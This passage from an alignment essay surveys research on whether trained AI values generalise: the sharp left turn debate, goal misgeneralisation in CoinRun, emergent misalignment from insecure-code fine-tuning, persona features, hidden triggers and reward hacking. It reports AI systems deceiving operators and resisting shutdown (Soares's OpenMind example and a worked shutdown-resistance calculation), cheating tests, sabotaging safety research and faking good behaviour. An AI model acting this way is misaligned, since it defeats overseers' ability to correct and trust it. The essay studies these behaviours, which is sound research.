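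In November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished research tasks without human help:

| Human work the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. But the task length at which they succeeded half the time was still only two or three hours, far below the 12 hours METR had measured for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but the gap is what one would expect if work inside a company is messier than METR's tasks, as METR says it is.

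Ramez Naam, a technology writer, draws a stronger conclusion from this gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI does in practice, and that the error is growing. His evidence is that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's table doesn't contradict him, because agents can get much better at succeeding sometimes without becoming much more reliable.

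Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise in its figures may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. The rates will rise even if the agents stay the same if researchers have learned to pick tasks that suit them, but will understate the improvement if researchers have started assigning more ambitious tasks.

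Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished may need a lot of correction.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where their ideas had come from. Those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said their own idea started working only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas. One interviewee had no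 confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. These are recollections by people who used Codex all day, but they fit the other evidence that AI is moving from carrying out ideas towards playing a small part in coming up with them.

METR tried to measure how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks there, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives their conclusions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom works by itself.

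Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check these estimates. The measure of progress covers well-defined, easily verified tasks, so a model could double its pace on those while its research judgement hardly improved.

### Scoring the predictions of 2021

In the later of Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversations about science, Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". Yudkowsky had the same sense, though he thought mathematics might be less shallow than Go, and pointed out that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics. Both expected that mastering mathematics would take new techniques. Yudkowsky had already accepted that a shallow system might prove a hard theorem.

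Companies have since used reinforcement learning to make rapid gains in mathematics, as they did in coding. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, and warned that the others could contain errors. The number of manuscripts is weak evidence of their quality, but a proof that passes such a check is correct whoever wrote it. Ngo was right that AI would make substantial progress in mathematics, but it is much harder to tell whether it did so "shallowly".

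Yudkowsky was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not start producing reasonable, correct science papers, and he was right. For GPT-5 he answered "largely 'nope'", assuming it would be GPT-3 with more layers and more training. That prediction is harder to judge, because Kirgis and colleagues list two AI systems whose papers passed peer review in 2025. One paper was accepted at a workshop and the other, which people helped to prepare, at a major conference.

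Those acceptances wouldn't have impressed Yudkowsky. He told Ngo that many published papers only rearrange plausible sentences, and that programs had fooled reviewers before. Ngo replied that this made it harder to find a test on which they disagreed. Peer review is a noisy test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Grading by original authors is much stricter, and two models newer than GPT-5 failed it. Yudkowsky's doubt therefore held up well into 2026, at least for ambitious research with no automatic check. But these models had also been trained with reinforcement learning and could write out long chains of reasoning, so they aren't just larger versions of GPT-3, which is what he was talking about.

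He also thought science harder than mathematics, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and find experiments that distinguish between them. Science has been harder for AI so far, though perhaps for a different reason. Companies can train a model on millions of checked proofs, but they have no comparable supply of checked research decisions. The agents in the NeurIPS papers chose their experiments badly even though they had easy access to what they were studying. Their experiments ran entirely on computers, and they had money left to run more.

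In another exchange, Ngo predicted that AI would do better research than a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence before it became generally intelligent. Yudkowsky doubted that gradient descent could achieve this without much general intelligence. Today's agents run experiments that very few untrained people could run, but this may not settle the disagreement. Either Yudkowsky was wrong, or the agents have more general intelligence than many people credit them with. Yudkowsky had allowed for the second possibility. He told Ngo that it might well be possible to train a system until it produced credible ideas about nanotechnology, but that the system would then probably no longer be safely shallow.

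A model might prove a theorem because it found a new way to look at the problem, or because it tried 10,000 standard tricks and one worked, and the proof could be the same either way. To tell which happened, we need to see how performance changes when the model has less room to search. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports one such test, in which Astra had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Its 50% time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, while the researchers had earlier predicted about 7 minutes by 2028.

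Astra can therefore solve some problems without written reasoning that would take a person half an hour. This counts against the idea that it only strings together many trivial written steps. Its thinking may still be shallow, because a network can apply thousands of narrow rules in parallel in a single pass, as smaller models do when they subtract. The half-hour estimate is also rough, because the tasks were nearly too easy for Astra.

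### Where answers are cheap to check

AI abilities have grown fastest in fields where results can be checked quickly and conclusively. A computer can quickly test a formal proof or a program, so a company can let a model make thousands of attempts and train it on the ones that pass. Testing a design for a molecular motor is also conclusive, but it is slow because somebody has to build the motor first. Peer review is faster but much less conclusive. There may be no good way to check the choice of a research direction until years later, when people can see what came of it.

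Companies may also find ways to train judgement. Kirgis and colleagues note that the agents' own reviewers kept rejecting papers that deserved rejection, and that an AI able to recognise good research could supply the reward for reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record, and such a reviewer couldn't be used to train a good researcher.

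Designing a pivotal act would involve problems of every kind, some much easier to check than others. For the nanomachines that melt GPUs, a computer could check parts of the control software, and a laboratory could test a single bearing. The only decisive test of the finished swarm would be to release it. Whether melting GPUs would leave the world safe five years later is a judgement about governments and companies that can't be tested beforehand. The machine that scans brains so that researchers can think faster is a better candidate in this respect, because its makers could try it on a mouse first. That test would be slow and expensive, but it could be done before anyone had to rely on the design.

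## Why might values carry over less far than abilities, or further?

A trustworthy design for a pivotal act needs both ability and good values to carry over from training, and one may carry over much further than the other. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) expects ability to carry over further. He predicts that some team will eventually train an AI that works so well outside its training distribution that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, much as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He expects the AI's trained values to fail at the same moment, and calls this the "sharp left turn".

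Soares allows that an AI could become smarter without redesigning itself, since humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. He compares alignment to mastering any other scientific field and doesn't think it is extraordinarily difficult. He is pessimistic mainly because he thinks almost nobody is working on the hard part.

### OpenMind's good luck

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. Its staff describe an objective in English, and the systems pursue it. The systems learn to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for letting real operators shut them down. They also learn not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, a building game. They answer moral questions as well as they answer any others, and OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy.

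Then the AI's abilities spread far beyond the games. It still follows OpenMind's training not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, but it no longer follows its training about shutdown. It starts trying to stay switched on, and deceives its operators when that helps.

Soares thinks abilities carry over because wishful thinking loses games, ruins experiments and wastes money, so training on any of these tasks pushes an AI towards the same accurate habits of thought. He calls this an attractor well, because systems that start in different places move towards the same point. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that reality "hits back" at a wrong belief, but nothing similar corrects a goal that matches the intended one in every training situation and differs elsewhere.

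Better predictions help a planner whatever standard it uses to score outcomes, so that standard is what Soares calls a free parameter. The warehouse robot could never have learned whether its engineers meant the loading bay or the yellow door just by becoming a better driver.

The last part of the argument concerns instrumental incentives, which are reasons to do something because it helps with almost any goal. Staying switched on is the usual example. Suppose an AI expects to complete 100 units of its project if it keeps running and 10 if people shut it down, and training has made it unwilling to resist shutdown unless it expects to gain more than 30 units. If its best plan for resisting has a 20% chance of success, it would gain 18 units on average, so it complies. If it becomes more capable and finds a plan with a 50% chance, it would gain 45 units on average, so it resists, even though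 its values haven't changed.

This assumes that the AI weighs its restraint against its project. An AI that didn't care whether it was shut down, or that wanted its operators to be able to correct it, wouldn't make this trade-off. Soares thinks such an AI is very hard to create.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, restates the argument with two examples. In the first, an AI has learned from its training data the false rule that answers to problems with logarithms usually start with a 2. When it uses the rule to model a suspension bridge, the results make no sense, so it finds the error and stops trusting the rule. In the second, an AI has learned to be nice but also to make people psychologically dependent on it, because the people who rated its answers rewarded both. It may notice this desire in itself, but the desire doesn't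 make its calculations go wrong, so whether the AI gets rid of it depends on what else the AI wants.

The essay adds that the AI with the intended values may not get the best score in training. A sincere AI sometimes tells its raters things they don't want to hear, and then scores lower than one that flatters them. Training would then push the AI's goal away from the intended one, which is worse than leaving it undetermined.

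In a follow-up post, Soares considers the objection that every training update also carries a little information about what the AI should aim for. If so, developers with a good enough measure of success could keep training until the AI was both capable and good. He answers that many of the AI's gains in ability will come from outside training, just as humans get many of their abilities from textbooks rather than genes. His argument is much weaker if he is wrong about that.

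### Food, sex and contraception

Soares's main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well genes spread copies of themselves through children and other relatives. Apes couldn't reason about fitness, so they evolved hunger and a liking for sex instead. Humans can reason about it, but they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without conceiving. Many people would like their beliefs to be more accurate, but hardly anybody wants to stop enjoying good meals and eat only as much as reproduction requires.

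Not everyone agrees that this was a failure. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, reports in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that two other writers think selection did rather well, since most people still want children and humanity hasn't died out. Byrnes thinks the question has no answer until somebody says exactly what selection was supposed to achieve.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the precedent altogether. Selection acts on genes, which build a brain, and the brain learns from its own signals, such as pleasure and pain. Pope conservatively assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while selection takes a single step. Before culture, nearly all of this learning was lost when the person died. Even if people pass on only one part in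 10,000 of what they learn, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genes. So human abilities grew quickly once people could hand down knowledge, and selection was far too slow to correct what they wanted.

Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce an AI's behaviour, and developers can pause training at any point to check the results. Pope argues that to repeat evolution's failure, a company would have to build a second learner inside the first, leave the company's wishes out of the inner learner's training signal, give the inner learner billions of times more computing power than the outer process, and never supervise it. He compares the evolutionary argument to a car maker worrying that its cars will explode because another company used landmines as hubcaps.

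Pope also objects to treating the ancient savannah as training and the modern world as deployment. A person who loves ice cream grew up with it, rather than learning to eat on the savannah and then moving to a city. Ancient and modern humans are two separate training runs of the same kind of learner, so the difference between them doesn't show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

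Human history is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI's values will differ from the intended ones. But frequent correction helps only if it catches the mistake. The warehouse robot received millions of updates, all consistent with heading for the yellow door. The free-parameter argument does not rely on evidence from apes, so Pope's objection does not refute it.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) objects to Pope's claim that we should stop citing a case once we understand why it happened and know that the cause is absent from AI. Mowshowitz thinks this standard is too high and would throw out most arguments from precedent. He may be right, but a precedent does lose most of its weight when its cause is missing. A reader of Pope's essay raised a more awkward point, that humans made a second leap when they took up farming and built complex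 societies. They already had culture by then, so the start of culture can't explain that leap.

Pope expects alignment methods to survive most advances in ability. He lists eight methods and eleven advances, and predicts that none of the 88 pairs will interfere catastrophically, though some will need ordinary engineering repairs. He sensibly suggests that researchers test pairs picked at random, but most of the advances on his list make training more efficient or more stable. If a method for teaching honesty still works with a faster training algorithm, we learn little about whether the AI will stay honest after it has worked out how to take over a laboratory. Pope considers it riskier for AIs to keep refining their own training data, because the feedback could lead them away from human values.

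### Is judging easier than doing?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) argues the opposite of Soares's prediction in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He starts from a guess in a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the main model is trained to score highly on those predictions. The guess was that the reward model usually generalises better than the main model.

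Millidge thinks we should expect values to carry over further than abilities, because judging is easier than doing. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes 23 divisions if you try the primes in order, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Reward models are often small additions to a large model, and they work without much special effort. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. People also discuss their values constantly, so a language model learns about those values in detail from ordinary text.

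Byrnes, for example, says he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI that had acquired his preferences could apply them to inventions far beyond his abilities. This would be very useful for a pivotal act, since people could pass on what they care about without being able to imagine what the AI would design.

The super-plague is an easy case, though, because the outcome is obvious from its name. With a DNA sequence, somebody has to work out what it will do before anyone can object to it, and that takes ability. This is harder for human supervisors than for an AI with good values, because an AI clever enough to design the sequence can probably predict its effects.

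Millidge also warns that a capable AI trained directly against a reward model may find the model's mistakes. Suppose a judge approves one in every 10,000 bad plans. That is an excellent record if the judge sees only one plan. But if an AI searches through a million plans, of which ten are good, the judge will approve about 100 bad plans along with the ten good ones. An approved plan would have about a 91% chance of being bad.

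He advises assuming that anything uncertain is bad. That is sensible for most of what an AI does, but a pivotal act would have consequences nobody has seen before. An AI that followed this advice strictly would reject every proposed act, so its makers would have to tell it which uncertainties to accept.

### Knowing what people value and caring about it

An AI can understand human values very well and still not act on them, just as a con artist who preys on lonely people may understand loneliness better than their friends do. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes the aim of alignment as getting models to behave well for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in situations nobody can check.

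Millidge accepts that there is a gap. He thinks it would be trivial to close in a pure planner, because engineers could put the learned picture of human values into the separate part that scores outcomes. But he doesn't fully understand how to close it in an AI that combines planning with trained habits. In today's language models, nobody can identify a single part that does the scoring.

Soares argues in his follow-up that even a simple goal doesn't help if we can't get an AI to pursue it. Diamond is just carbon atoms in a certain arrangement, a much simpler idea than honesty. Yet he thinks we have basically no idea how to build an AI that would go on making as much diamond as possible after its abilities had spread far beyond its training.

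The order in which an AI learns things is a reason for more hope that its values will carry over. No ape had the concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not tie an ape's motives to it. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about honesty before its developers begin to reward honest answers. One reader of Byrnes's review said such a model has probably learned from court judgments, philosophy books and millions of anecdotes with other people's reactions to them, among other sources. Another argued that motives built on concepts should carry over further than motives built on sensations such as sweetness, which were all that genes could specify.

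This is probably the best argument against using evolution as a guide to an AI's values, and Soares's own account of the apes supports it. Training could therefore attach an AI's motives to the right concept. But the model has also read a great deal about pleasing people, and rewarding answers that seem honest could strengthen either the concept of honesty or the concept of pleasing people. Reading about good behaviour also doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effect of training on documents about aligned AI weakened in tests further from that training.

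### How much the AI learns by itself

Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they have different AIs in mind. He starts with a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data. They have to produce ideas, throw out the bad ones and build on the rest. AlphaZero could also improve by itself, but only because the rules of the game determined who had won. The mathematicians can judge whether an idea makes sense, and people can do the same in law, business or military strategy, where there is no perfect judge.

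An AI that could do all this in any field would keep finding options that its trainers never thought of. Each discovery would change its situation and move it further from its training distribution.

Byrnes replaces evolution with a demigod called Ev, who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. She gives people a taste for sugar and a dislike of pain, tests them in Africa, is satisfied, and leaves. When she comes back, she finds ice cream, video games, and people taking Ozempic because they don't like the appetite she gave them. The drives still work as she built them, but she could hardly have predicted the results.

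Pope's arithmetic doesn't apply to this version, because Ev designs a learner on purpose, as a company would. The remaining issue is that she left it alone for so long. Millidge's argument is most likely to be right if people check each of an AI's discoveries as it appears, because they can then say what they think of the new options. If the AI makes thousands of discoveries between checks, it has to use its values to settle questions that nobody has considered, perhaps in concepts that nobody taught it.

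Byrnes expects companies to build AIs that learn without people in the loop. He leans towards pessimism, but he writes that whether good motives could survive such learning seems "neither fine-by-default nor doomed". In January 2025 he thought public models did very little of this kind of learning. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and built on its own notes, though games are limited settings with a definite way to win.

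A pivotal act might be easier in one respect, because the AI designing it would have to keep good values only until the project ended. Much of Byrnes's worry is about AIs that have to keep good values through endless rounds of discovery, because he doubts that AIs that only solve the technical problems people set them would be enough to keep the world safe. In a footnote, he names pivotal acts as a possible exception. Soares recommends giving the first AGIs limited goals that end the period of danger. But even a short project could take the AI a long way from its training if it had to invent a new science to finish.

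### Which parts can anyone test?

*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) divides the sharp left turn hypothesis into separate claims. It treats two of them as optional because they make the danger worse but the hypothesis doesn't depend on them.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Abilities extend to many fields without extra training in each | New models still need practice in each new field |
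| Optional: they extend to all these fields at the same time | Some abilities stay far behind others |
| Optional: they do so in a sudden jump | Abilities in new fields grow steadily |
| Alignment methods that used to work stop working | Old methods still work on much more capable models |
| People can't prevent this or put it right | Warnings come early enough for people to act on them |

The record so far goes against the optional claims. AI has become very good at mathematics while its research judgement has stayed poor, and METR's time horizons have grown by repeated doubling rather than in a single jump. But a sudden jump can still follow steady progress. Suppose an AI gets steadily better at chemistry, planning and programming but forgets its work at the end of each day. Giving it a lasting memory would make all three skills much more useful at once. Krakovna and colleagues suggest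 that something similar could happen when an AI comes to understand its own situation, including how its training works, and can use that knowledge in its plans.

Soares anticipated the objection that no evidence could count against his view. He said in advance that he would not be reassured by models that answer moral questions just as well as other questions. Chimps follow human cues better than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think a chimp made much more intelligent would be more likely than a squirrel to give up its hunger drive for the sake of genetic fitness. He expects scores on alignment tests to improve before the turn and give people a false sense of security.

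He also said that a better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind. AIs passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn might too, but he couldn't say which thresholds and only hoped to recognize them when he saw them. A full superintelligence that never took the turn would convince him, though too late to be of use. He admitted that most of the advance warning he expects has already arrived, so people who still doubt him will probably go on doubting until it is too late.

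Bayes's rule shows how much a given observation should matter:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if no turn is coming ÷ chance if one is coming)

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone starts at even odds on whether a turn is coming. If good answers to moral questions have a 95% chance when no turn is coming and a 90% chance when one is, seeing them raises the probability of no turn from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose an AI masters several sciences it never trained on and still lets people shut it down. If that has a 90% chance without a turn and a 30% chance with one, seeing it raises the probability of no turn from 50% to 75%. So Soares can reasonably give little weight to good answers to moral questions.

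But he can't dismiss the successes forever. On the same figures, a bad answer would double the odds that a turn is coming, and anyone who counts failures as evidence for a turn must also count each success as slight evidence against one. Twenty independent successes would raise the probability of no turn to about 75%. Successes from one company's successive models would raise it less, because the models are trained by similar methods and so are far from independent.

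Optimists rely heavily on how current models behave. *Alignment will happen by default* argues this way, but names the sharp left turn as the biggest objection, along with the possibility that today's AIs behave well only because they aren't yet clever enough to take over. In the comments on his review, Byrnes said that the turn hasn't happened yet, so watching today's models can't settle the argument. A reader answered that if progress is continuous, a turn without warning would be surprising.

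Whether researchers can test the hypothesis in time therefore depends mostly on whether abilities jump suddenly. If abilities spread gradually, researchers can introduce an AI to one new field at a time and check whether it still accepts correction there. If they jump, the first real test would come when the AI was already dangerous. Soares could make his view easier to test by naming his thresholds, and Pope could do the same by saying how large an advance in ability an alignment method must survive for that to be meaningful evidence.

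## What have experiments shown about how trained values carry over?

Nobody can yet test the values of an AI that designs pivotal acts, but since 2021 researchers have tested what simpler systems pursue outside their training conditions. Some of these systems lose their competence, while others stay competent but pursue an unintended goal, like the warehouse robot that heads for the yellow door. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation.

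A system's "goal" here is whatever goal best predicts its behaviour, whether or not anyone can find it inside the network. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training. Otherwise, it may have pursued the wrong goal only because it couldn't achieve the right one.

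### The coin at the end of the level

The classic demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right. Only the coin earned a reward, but getting the coin and running to the right-hand end required the same moves in every level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

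In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 new levels. This was only slightly better than a program that just moves or jumps to the right, which got the coin in 55.5% because the coin is often in its path. Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining 3.6 percentage points come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

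Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels, and 2% was enough to make the failure much rarer. So a small change to the training levels can be enough to teach the right goal, provided somebody has thought of the wrong one and can build situations where the two goals lead to different behavior.

Koch and colleagues also found that no single wrong goal explained both the agent's behaviour and its reward estimates. One part of the agent chose the moves, and another part, the critic, estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place its critic rated highest. Anyone who had used the critic's estimates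 to work out the agent's goal would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, tried to correct the agent's goal without any new rewards, using a proprietary method. Their agent explored 50 of the changed levels and produced two hypotheses about what had earned the reward in training. When a person chose between them by looking at two pictures, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. When it had to pursue both goals at once, it got the coin in 65.4%. Asking people which goal they meant is sensible, but this agent could explore the new levels before the choice mattered, and an AI carrying out a pivotal act might not be able to explore safely first.

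Shah and colleagues collected further cases, including one with Gopher, a DeepMind language model. They gave it ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknown quantities, each showing the model asking for the missing values before answering. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was.

One experiment especially relevant to a pivotal act placed an agent in a simulated forest, where it earned rewards for chopping down trees and the trees grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, it had to get better at chopping whether its goal was to "chop sustainably" or "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly the whole forest, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. In a version where a cleared forest never grew back, the agent destroyed it permanently. The agent was never moved to a new environment,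 but as its ability grew, the two goals came to require different behavior.

These agents learned only from pixels or grids and had no information about what a person might want with a coin. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so we might hope it would pick the intended goal more often.

### From insecure code to murder

Betley and colleagues tested something close to this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. Nothing in the data concerned violence, politics or AI.

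The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would wish for. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the answers included enslaving humanity and baking antifreeze into a husband's muffins. On eight selected questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers.

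The usually quoted figure of 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers picked partly because the answers were interesting. On a larger set of 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. When they reworded the original eight to resemble programming tasks, the rate rose to 65%.

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, they trained the model on secure answers to the same requests. In the other, they kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the standard test. The second control used the same insecure code, so the code alone can't explain the original model's misalignment. The new requests changed what a reader could infer about whoever wrote the code.

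A rough calculation shows why that could matter. Suppose a model can write as an honest programmer or as a malicious one, and starts at odds of 999 to 1 in favour of honesty. Suppose also that the malicious programmer slips a security hole into 90% of answers and the honest one into 10%. Then

new odds of malice = old odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.1)

for each insecure answer. After four such answers the odds are 6,561 to 999, or about 87% in favour of malice. But if the user asked for a security hole, both programmers would supply one. The ratio is then 1, and the odds don't move however many examples the model sees. Gradient descent doesn't literally do this sum, but it does strengthen whatever makes the training answers more likely.

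### Looking for the villain inside the network

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence of something like this inside GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they first showed that the effect extends beyond code. Training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance also produced it, and more strongly, while training on correct advice about the same subjects did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to get money quickly.

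To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separated the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most during the bad training, then tested whether these affected behaviour. They turned each one up in the original GPT-4o to see whether it would start giving misaligned answers, and turned the strongest ones down in the misaligned models to see whether those models would stop.

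Ten features stood out. The most powerful one, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm and satirical bad advice. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during its initial training on internet text. Strengthening a bad character is then an easy way to make bad car advice more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

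Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers during reinforcement learning also produced the effect. A reward is only a number, so it can't have taught the model what a villain is like. This is good evidence that the model had already learned the villain character before this training. Some of the models trained this way described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

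Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Turning up single features produced misaligned answers as much as 62% of the time, and turning them down returned misaligned models almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

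This is the best explanation so far, but it is incomplete. Different kinds of bad advice produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, and none matched any single feature. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the damage varied from question to question. The model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would go badly, which fits the idea that training draws on tendencies the model already has.

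The persona account is worrying for anyone who wants an AI to design a pivotal act, because an engineer who finds one bad habit in the AI can't assume that it is confined to one area. But the account also suggests that values don't consist of thousands of independent rules that must each carry over to a new subject. If a good character is as easy to strengthen as a bad one, good conduct might carry over just as widely.

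### How often does it happen?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Three more showed it in one of two training runs. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, because almost any fine-tuning can make a model behave slightly worse.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models throughout training. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, when its answers to other questions were still normal, and became misaligned only later. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable by-product of training for too long.

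That is useful to somebody fine-tuning a chatbot, but it is less reassuring about more capable AI. Both of the models with consistent misalignment had more than 200 billion weights, and larger models tended to be worse affected. Smaller models can be affected too. Other researchers used bad advice instead of code and produced misalignment 40% of the time in a model with 14 billion weights. But none of these results suggest that the problem fades as models grow. Early stopping also depends on having a test that can detect when misalignment begins.

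### Repairs that hold only in some places

Misalignment learned in training can look very easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on the same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5%. But the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code, so some of the effect of the original training remained.

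In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether misalignment persists when harmful training data is mixed with harmless data. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, and most developers would have judged it safe. When the researchers asked the same questions but requested the answers as Python code, 25% were misaligned. They trained another model on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the others were safe. It gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

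Dubiński and colleagues also retested the control condition, in which models are trained on examples of a user requesting insecure code for a class. *Emergent Misalignment* had found no misalignment in these models. When Dubiński and colleagues gave the test questions a similar classroom context, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, but only 0.3% of GPT-4o's were. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had reported a similar effect from a short note about teaching a cybersecurity class.

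So several remedies reduce misbehaviour overall, but some of it still appears when a trigger is present. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews such remedies and also finds that they often suppress the behaviour without removing it. Early stopping can also leave misbehaviour in place. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own tests with hostile prompts, one of two models whose training they had stopped early behaved much like its fully trained version.

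Dubiński and colleagues could find the triggers because they had chosen the bad data themselves. A company that doesn't know which of its training examples were harmful would have to guess what the triggers were. The makers of an AI for a pivotal act would face the same problem, and the decisive task might contain a trigger that was in none of their tests.

### When training rewards cheating

Companies sometimes accidentally reward models for cheating during training. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes a set of tests may find a way to end the tests before they check anything. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

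In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks of the kind Anthropic uses in practice. The model learned to cheat, but it also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged AI safety research, and pretended to be better behaved than it was.

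Anthropic then applied ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on conversations. The misbehaviour disappeared in tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent, with tools and a task to carry out. An AI designing a pivotal act would also be working as an agent.

A technique called inoculation prompting worked much better. While the model was learning to cheat, the researchers added an instruction that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. As in the classroom control, cheating that is allowed is little evidence of the character of whoever does it. Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training its Claude models.

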